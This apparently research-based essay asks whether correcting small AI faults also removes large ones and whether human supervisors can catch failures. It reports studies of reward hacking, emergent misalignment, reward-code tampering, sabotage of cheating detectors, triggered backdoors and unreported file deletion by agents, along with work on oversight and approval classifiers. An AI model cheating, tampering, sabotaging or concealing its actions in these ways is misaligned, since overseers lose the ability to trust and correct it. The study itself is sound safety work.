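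An injury target discourages reporting, because a site manager whose bonus depends on having few injuries loses money with every report. NASA's system encourages reporting by protecting the pilots who file. It also collects descriptions of how things went wrong, so analysts can pick out the few events that could have killed hundreds of people. A near miss with a mountain and a passenger's sprained ankle would each add one to an incident count, but only the near miss reveals a hazard that could destroy an airplane.

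### How records can mislead

Underreporting can reverse the apparent relationship between small and large failures. Suppose a careful site has 100 minor accidents and 1 death, and a careless site of the same size has 200 minor accidents and 2 deaths over the same period. Minor and fatal accidents are then proportional, as Heinrich's triangle implies. But the careful site reports 80% of its minor accidents, while the careless one, which punishes people for reporting, reports 20%. The careful site will therefore record 80 minor accidents and 1 death, and the careless one 40 minor accidents and 2 deaths.

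Suppressed reports can bias accident records, since employers can discourage a worker from reporting a cut hand but can hardly conceal a death. The BP panel thought the company's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses, so BP had an incomplete picture of process safety.

A new target can have the same effect over time. If it cuts reported minor accidents by 60% without preventing any, deaths will not fall, and it will look as if preventing minor accidents is useless.

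Accident rates also depend on the measure of exposure. Barnett and Wang point out that most airline accidents happen during takeoff, approach or landing. If average flights became twice as long and nothing else changed, fatal accidents per flying hour would fall by almost half, even though each flight would be almost as dangerous as before. On a construction site, hiring subcontractors and leaving their injuries out of the main contractor's statistics could similarly lower the injury rate without making the work safer.

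Studying famous disasters introduces another bias, because the cases are chosen for having ended in disaster. Dekker and Pitzer (2016), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, write that industries whose minor-injury rates have stopped improving are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents. Some accidents like these would be expected even if injury rates had no bearing on the risk. Suppose 100 refineries each have a 1% chance of a major explosion a year, whatever their injury rates, and half have good rates. Over 20 years, about ten explosions will happen at refineries with good injury rates and about ten at the others. A book could describe the first ten in convincing detail, but to show that good injury rates raise the risk, its author would also have to count the refineries that did not explode.

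### How long it takes to notice a doubling

Even an accurate and complete record contains few disasters. Suppose we know that a plant averages one large accident a decade, and we want to find out whether a new safeguard has doubled that rate. Let λ be the number of accidents expected at the old rate over the whole observation period. If accidents happen independently, the actual number will typically differ from its average by about the square root of that average.

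1. To limit false alarms to 5%, we conclude that the rate has risen only if the count exceeds λ + 1.645√λ.
2. If the rate has doubled, the average count is 2λ and its typical variation is √(2λ).
3. To have an 80% chance of noticing, the threshold has to be 0.84 times that variation below the new average:

2λ − 0.84√(2λ) = λ + 1.645√λ.

Dividing by √λ gives √λ = 1.645 + 0.84√2, or about 2.83, so λ is about 8. At one accident a decade, we would have to watch for about 80 years. This assumes the counts follow a bell curve. An exact calculation gives slightly more than nine expected accidents, or just over 90 years.

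Smaller increases take much longer to detect. The table uses the same approximation.

| Real increase in the rate | Expected accidents at the old rate | Time at one a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 80 years |
| 50% | 29 | 290 years |
| 20% | 165 | 1,650 years |

These figures also assume that we know the old rate. If we have to estimate it from an equally long period before the safeguard, we need about 18 expected accidents in each period to detect a doubling, which means 180 years before and 180 after. The estimated trend can also change depending on where we divide the periods. Barnett and Wang found that passenger death risk on the large US airlines rose by 60% between 1977–1986 and 1987–1996. When they moved 1987 into the first period, the risk fell instead.

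A decade without a large accident is weak evidence that a safeguard works. A plant that averages one large accident a decade has a 37% chance of having none in the next ten years. If a safeguard doubled that rate, the chance would still be 14%.

Combining records from many sites makes a change in the accident rate much easier to detect. A hundred similar plants that each average one accident a decade have ten a year between them, so a doubling of the rate at all of them would probably show up within a year. This works for road deaths and mine accidents, but less well for central banks or nuclear reactors, which are few and differ from each other. It also requires accidents at different plants to be independent, which they would not be if a fault in shared software caused them.

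By this calculation, a modest effect could easily escape notice. British construction has about 40 deaths a year across all firms, so the industry would take about four years to reach the 165 expected deaths needed to detect a 20% increase. Sherratt and Dainty could include serious injuries, which are more common, but had only major contractors' sites to study. To get an answer sooner, researchers have to measure something that changes before disasters do, as a later section discusses.

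### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI failures are young and depend mostly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm or near harm involving AI and groups reports about the same event into one incident. Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from the year before, and 362 in 2025, up 55%.

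It is hard to say whether AI became more dangerous per use over that time. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2025 and 800 million that October. If other AI use grew as fast, incidents per user fell. But the number of users is a poor measure of exposure, because a user who once asked for a recipe may now let an AI agent handle their email. The number of tasks of each kind that people delegate would be a better measure, but AI companies know this far better than the public does.

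News coverage omits most minor failures, and the share it omits changes over time. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 minor failures and 10 severe ones every year. At first, journalists cover 1% of the minor failures and 80% of the severe ones, so a database built from news reports records 100 minor failures and 8 severe ones, making 7% of its incidents severe. A few years later, minor failures such as invented refund policies are no longer news, and journalists cover only 0.1% of them. The database now records 10 minor failures and 8 severe ones, so the severe share has risen to 44% even though the actual number of each hasn't changed. Such a change in coverage could explain part of the shift from refund policies to wrongful-death suits in the insurance report by Trout and colleagues.

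Companies have also begun to report some incidents to governments. Since August 2025, the European Union has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These rules should make records of severe events more complete, but they don't cover the everyday errors that would also have to be counted. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders will see only anonymized summaries, the first due in 2027.

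The databases are more useful for learning what can go wrong. A single well-described incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible and help other developers prevent it, as United's near miss could have helped TWA. To find out whether fixing small faults in AI systems makes large failures more frequent, researchers would need counts of small faults and large failures, the number of tasks the systems performed, and the date of each fix. No public database yet combines all of these.

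## Does training away an AI model's small faults also remove its large ones?

AI developers can test whether two faults have the same causes by training a model against one and then measuring the other, which safety managers can't do for cut hands and fatal explosions.

A fault here is any gap between what a model does and what its developers intended, from flattering a user to sabotaging code. Many of the experiments concern reward hacking, which researchers often call cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term when training leads a model to unintended solutions that still earn a high reward. For example, a coding model might rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program.

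### How feedback corrects a model

A language model first learns to predict text, which produces what developers call the base model. They then correct it through reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. Each response gets a score from a person, an automatic test, or a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's ratings.
3. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

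Training can directly penalize a fault only when it appears. In a million training responses, a fault that occurs once in 100 responses appears about 10,000 times, while one that occurs once in 10 million probably doesn't appear at all.

A toy model shows how uneven the correction can be. Suppose every possible response has its own adjustable weight, good responses are many and varied, and every fault scores one point less than a good response. In the simplest training method, the average change in the logarithm of a response's weight is proportional to p × (score − average score), where p is the response's current probability. For a fault, this gives approximately

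dp/dt = −p², and so 1/p(t) = 1/p(0) + t,

where t measures the amount of training. A fault that started at 1 in N ends at 1 in N + t. If t is 100,000, a fault that started at 1 in 100 ends at about 1 in 100,000, while one that started at 1 in 10 million stays roughly where it was. The rare fault would need a penalty 100,000 times as large to receive the same initial correction as the common one.

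A real model uses the same billions of parameters to produce all its responses, so correcting one also changes others, including some that never came up in training. The disagreement is about how far that effect reaches.

### Shared cause or filter

Small and large faults may share a cause, such as a general tendency to do whatever earns a high score. If so, correcting the small faults would weaken that cause and make the large ones rarer too. Alternatively, training may remove only the faults it encounters and leave rare or unseen ones in place. The remaining faults would then skew toward large ones, as suppression bias skews wildfires toward severe ones.

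In the earlier example, a model commits 1,000 small faults and 10 large ones per million tasks, and training removes 95% of the small ones.

| Per million tasks | Small faults | Large faults | Share of large faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After, with a fully shared cause | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| After, with a perfect filter | 50 | 10 | 17% |

Large faults don't become more frequent per task under either hypothesis. The total number of large faults could still rise if people delegate more work to a model that seems reliable. This would happen far sooner with a perfect filter than with a fully shared cause.

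A falling rate of small faults fits both hypotheses, so to tell them apart, researchers have to measure a fault that the training did not target.

### Small faults that spread

In several experiments, researchers have taught a model a minor fault and then looked for worse ones. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry or simple code. According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, the models then wrote fantasies about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions.

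Betley and colleagues (2025) had found a similar effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. It then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The flawed code was the same, so the model seems to have generalized from the apparent intention behind it.

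In November 2025, Anthropic reported the same kind of spread in a more realistic setting. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic took a pretrained model, told it about some ways to game its rewards, and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to deceive and sabotage without being trained to. When asked to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In August 2026, Anthropic published further evidence that cheating learned in training leads to more serious misbehavior, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

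*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that cheating spread from low-harm tasks to more harmful ones, and more so in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks varied in content, but all were synthetic and had a similar structure, which makes it easier for cheating to spread.

These findings are a good reason to correct small faults early, before they lead to worse ones. They are weaker evidence that a later correction will work, because correcting the small faults may not remove the larger ones they have already caused.

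### Corrections that stop short

Denison and colleagues (2024) tested late correction directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model that is weak by today's standards on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. Early on, it could flatter users about their political views, and later it could alter a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never been trained to change. It rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

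The team then retrained the model not to cheat in the early, milder environments. Although this retraining didn't target reward tampering, it made tampering less common without eliminating it, so both hypotheses are partly right here. The remaining tampering would be easy to miss. Even at the original rate of 1 in 730, a developer who ran 100 trials would have an 87% chance of seeing none.

In its 2025 study, Anthropic gave the misaligned model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model works on its own through many steps and uses tools. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the model from cheating in the first place.

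Another remedy in the same study was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but its other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. Strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions also learns to disregard instructions. Here an attempt to suppress a small fault made larger ones more frequent, but only because it failed and training kept rewarding the cheating.

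A fault may also appear only under certain conditions. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. Safety training that never included the phrase would have had little to correct.

Even without further training, instructions can reduce some kinds of cheating more than others. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% of runs to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But the instructions increased cheating in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward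 probing the infrastructure that ran the test.

Probing infrastructure is arguably the more worrying kind of cheating, but its larger share of the remaining cheating doesn't mean it became more frequent. Total cheating fell to about a quarter of its original level, so even if all the remaining cheating was probing, probing increased only if it had made up less than about a quarter of the original cheating.

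Rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading between AI agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work). The experiments changed no model parameters, so they concern what agents pick up from their surroundings rather than what training removes. They support the idea that cheating carries over between tasks, and show that catching one cheat is a weak correction.

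Stronger oversight can also leave violations that are harder to find. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows this in a theoretical analysis of random audits.

In these studies, correction seems to carry over best to faults that arise in similar situations. Most of the studies used deliberately corrupted models, though, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens in the models people use.

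### A penalty that misses rare extremes

A reward model is itself imperfect, and a model under training may find responses that score far better than they deserve. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the base model gives response x and P(x) is the probability that the trained model does. It is an average over the trained model's responses, so a drastic change in a very rare response can cost almost nothing.

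Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this matters. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error in its score. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail under the base model, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model without being any more useful.

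Their construction picks a very large threshold t and makes errors above it happen with probability c/t. This raises the average error by at least about c, because errors of at least t that occur with probability c/t contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average. Suppose the base model's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1, so that it averages 1.5. The table uses c = 10, and its fourth column gives the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance.

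| Threshold t | Responses with an error above t | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1 million | 16.5 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million | 16.5 |

In the last row, the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model is very small, and 99,999 of every 100,000 responses come from the same distribution as before. All of the apparent improvement comes from the one remaining response, whose score is wrong by more than a million.

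This can't happen with a light tail. If the error were Gaussian, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise its average by at most about 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the best policy's value without limit.

"Catastrophic" here means that optimization brings no benefit, not that it causes a disaster. The theorem doesn't establish how harmful the extreme responses are. They could be harmless nonsense that the reward model scores too highly, or they could be dangerous, and the KL penalty would be equally unable to detect them in either case.

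To test whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for responses with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, which is far from the trick in the table. But both reward models were small by today's standards, and a reward without an upper limit, such as money earned by an agent, could behave differently, though capping the reward prevents the problem.

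The chi-squared divergence in the table reacts much more strongly to rare extremes:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x).

Dividing by Q(x) makes it expensive to raise the probability of something the base model almost never does. If the error has standard deviation σ under the base model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under P − average error under Q ≤ σ √χ².

In the example σ is about 0.87, so a model with a chi-squared divergence of 1 could raise the average error by at most 0.87. Raising it by 15, as in the table, takes a divergence of at least 300.

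Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to guarantee an improvement in true reward. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation r in the situations the base model encounters. Let G be the gain in true reward and M the gain in measured reward, each in standard deviations under the base model. The same inequality then gives

G ≥ (M − √((1 − r²) χ²))/r.

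With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a gain of one standard deviation in measured reward guarantees a gain of at least half a standard deviation in true reward. The divergence has to cover the situations a model reaches as well as the actions it chooses there, since a small change in action can lead to new situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this kind of penalty on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar regulation and a language model. It often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty, and its results depended less on the penalty's strength.

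The guarantee requires the error to have a finite standard deviation. The error in the example has one, but an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² would not. The guarantee also controls averages better than rare events. With a chi-squared divergence of 1, a response that the base model gives once in a million could rise to about once in a thousand. Staying close to the base model does not remove faults it already has, and a strict limit on divergence also holds back useful behavior that is rare in the base model, such as solving a hard problem.

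### Forecasting faults that testing misses

Developers can't correct a rare fault they don't know about, but they may be able to predict it from near misses. Jones and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, and Schwarzer and Niekum have since built on it. The method gives every test prompt a risk score, such as −log(−log p), where p is the probability that the model produces a forbidden response. The score is informative even if the model never produces a forbidden response during the test. The method then plots the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line and extends it to rarer scores.

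Suppose that each tenfold increase in rarity raises the score by 1.

| Rarity of the prompt | Risk score | Probability of the forbidden response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −3 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 1 | 69% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably see no failure, yet the forecast is that one prompt in a million will usually cause one.

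The forecast depends on the line continuing. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of its error to noise, because the top scores in a small test vary by chance, and part to curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies. The forecast can also be far too low if real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. The researchers found serious errors in practice. On real prompts marked as toxic in users' chat records, the method underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all 11 models they tested.

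This is another form of the filter problem. Scores on common prompts carry information about rare faults if common and rare faults share a cause, but otherwise no forecaster that sees only common prompts can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by changing the model to make its scores on common prompts informative. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to forecast the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

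A model can also match its forecast by getting worse, so predictability alone doesn't make it safe. In an early version of the experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked adjustments that worked by raising a risk score.

In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. The most dangerous prompts made up 0.32% of the total, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The paper's training method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training that simply lowered risk reduced the worst-case probability of a leak about as much but cut the forecast error by a factor of less than 6, so a model can become less risky without becoming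 equally predictable.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid and avoid traps that appeared in only 0.15% of layouts. The new training reduced the forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. After a statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

On the real toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model as little as possible improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The total squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, a much smaller gain than in the password game.

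None of this solves the problem of faults that nobody has imagined, because the training sets included the rare, dangerous prompts, even though the small tests usually didn't. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried drawing the tests only from the mildest family of prompts and the deployments from harsher ones. The training still worked, but it needed samples of the harsher prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

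Because the risk score covered only the first word of a reply, they also checked that training hadn't just moved the leaks later in the reply. In 8,064 longer replies, the original version of a mid-sized model leaked the password 388 times, 170 of them only after the first word. The trained version never leaked it.

### What a cheating rate leaves out

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives developers and buyers public figures on how often models cheat. Each figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

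| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a shared-cause reading of these figures, in which cheating at low stakes is a sign of trouble at high stakes. The experiments on spreading give that reading some support. But the rate counts every run with cheating once, however much harm the cheating does. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That run counts the same as one with a harmless shortcut.

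The expected harm per run is the cheating rate multiplied by the average harm of a run with cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheats a tenth as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so it does less harm unless its average cheat is more than ten times as harmful. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the threshold is about 78 times. Individual failures can differ that much in severity. For example, an American crash with a death costs about 300 times as much as one without injuries. Nothing suggests that Astra's cheats are that much worse on average, but we can't rule it out from the published rate alone.

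A test of this size also cannot find very rare faults. Gray Swan's margins are wide even for ordinary cheating, where the 4.1% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Even 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found both mild and serious cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report. Some models submitted guessed answers. In another case, a setup error had made the task impossible, and a model kept going until it wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. It did no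 damage, but it shouldn't be measured on the same scale as submitting a guess.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. It classes 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant and 121, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a significant incident did 10 times as much harm as a minor one and a severe incident 100 times as much, the severe ones would account for about 62% of the total harm. The complaints are unverified, and an AI model sorted them. The real share of severe incidents is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy edit.

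Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks and on how clearly they define the rules. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its own ability, with a chess program available. Astra used the program in all 20 games. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled this out, Astra didn't use the program in any of five games. With only five games, a true rate as high as 45% would still produce that result one time in 20. But if most of the original cheating was a misunderstanding, clearer instructions would greatly lower the measured rate without making the model any less likely to do something it knows is forbidden.

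## Can people who supervise automated systems still stop a large failure?

Training leaves some faults in place, and developers often count on people to catch them. Someone watches the system or approves its actions, and takes over when it goes wrong. Cockpits, power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades, and researchers who studied them found early on that the better the automation works, the less prepared people are to take over when it fails.

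### What automation leaves to the operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it can't control the plant. Operators who seldom run a plant by hand get out of practice, yet they have to take over when it is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Even motivated people can keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. Operators also lose the warning of a developing fault, because an automatic controller hides the fault by correcting for it until it can correct no further. The steady power reading at Chernobyl was an example.

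People also miss things simply because they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. More automation improved performance while everything worked, and tended to reduce people's workload. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and knew less about the state of the system. These problems were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analyzing information. Experiments like these are usually short simulations, so they are better evidence about lost attention than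 about skills that fade over years.

Even if people perform worse when automation fails, there won't necessarily be more accidents, because automation also changes how many problems they have to handle. Suppose an operator working by hand faces 50 easy problems and 2 hard ones a year, and 0.5% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones end in an accident. That makes 0.45 accidents a year. Automation then handles all the easy problems but none of the hard ones. If the operator, now out of practice, fails on 30% of the hard ones, there are 0.6 accidents a year, a third more than before automation. If the automation could also handle one of the two hard problems, there would be 0.3 accidents a year, a third fewer than before automation.

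In the earlier model, a capped overseer made large deviations more frequent only if the system lost some of its own ability to correct them. An operator's fading skill is a loss of this kind. It does the most damage when automation handles the easy problems, which gave the operator practice, and leaves the hard ones for them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the airplane from stalling, which happens when the nose points too high for the wings to produce enough lift.

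The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the airplane climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later, the measured speed dropped so low that the computers rejected it and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The airplane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

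The two copilots at the controls had never trained for manual flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The captain was on a scheduled rest break and returned about a minute and a half into the emergency. Within seconds, the crew had gone from routine cruising to flying by hand in a mode they rarely used.

This is strong evidence that skilled people can fail to take over from automation, but not that they usually do. The BEA reviewed more than a dozen earlier failures of airspeed readings on similar airplanes, and all the crews had kept control. It also blamed the crash on several factors besides lack of practice, including the design of the warnings and poor cooperation between the pilots. Fatal accidents became much rarer during the decades when airlines automated their cockpits.

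### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask permission before running a command, opening a file or connecting to an outside service. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone proves little, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

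Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which an AI classifier, instead of the user, reviews each action. The counts below come from the published totals.

| | Person approved | Person blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Adding the testers' review would have raised that only to 89.6%, because they caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize, so the testers were worse at catching the ones that auto mode had missed.

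Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers may take more care with their own projects than the testers did. Developers also seem to examine some requests more closely than others, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, though a user may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger.

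The company also found that, among real sessions its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This doesn't establish which mode is safer per session. If the system had flagged one manual session in 1,000 but one auto mode session in 100, flagged sessions with such harm would have made up almost four times as large a share of all auto mode sessions as of all manual ones.

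Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for many users. It returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A person who has had little to review therefore takes over in sessions where the classifier has repeatedly blocked actions, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about.

Even a careful reviewer has limited time. Anthropic notes that permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At one minute each, 200 requests would take more than three hours. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 69% of whom agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents produce.

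People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, writes that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may work well for visible mistakes that develop slowly, but it can't stop a single command that deletes a database. The comparison may partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

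Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions closely. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about a security or privacy problem with agents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of one, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest.

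Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners said that how closely they check an agent's actions depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. These are their own accounts of their habits, and the associations don't prove that trust causes carelessness. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those in which the agent overstepped its task.

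### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of agents makes people worse at supervising them. They argue that users have to pursue their own goals, judge each action and follow a lot of technical detail all at once, so they tire and approve actions without looking. Over time, users also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes. Developers may then train new models on those careless approvals, which would teach the models that risky actions are acceptable.

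This position paper draws on studies of attention fatigue, overreliance and declining skills, but it doesn't measure whether supervising an agent for a year makes someone more likely to miss a disaster. Mitchell and colleagues raise the loop through training as a possibility but did not observe it.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured skill loss more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a study of Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the decline. But it measured how well doctors perform without automation, the ability that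 supervisors of automated systems need most.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published in July 2026 by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do routine research tasks properly. The team examines the agents' results and logs afterward instead of watching them work. It sometimes finds that an agent reached a plausible result through a shortcut or with misaligned data. Someone who saw only the result could have accepted it.

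Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective oversight from this work. Supervisors need to understand what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. Having a stop button doesn't help if they can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. Onnasch and colleagues' results make that plausible, but the fieldwork only describes how failures escaped notice in one laboratory. It doesn't measure how often this happens as agents become more reliable.

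### When alerts arrive together

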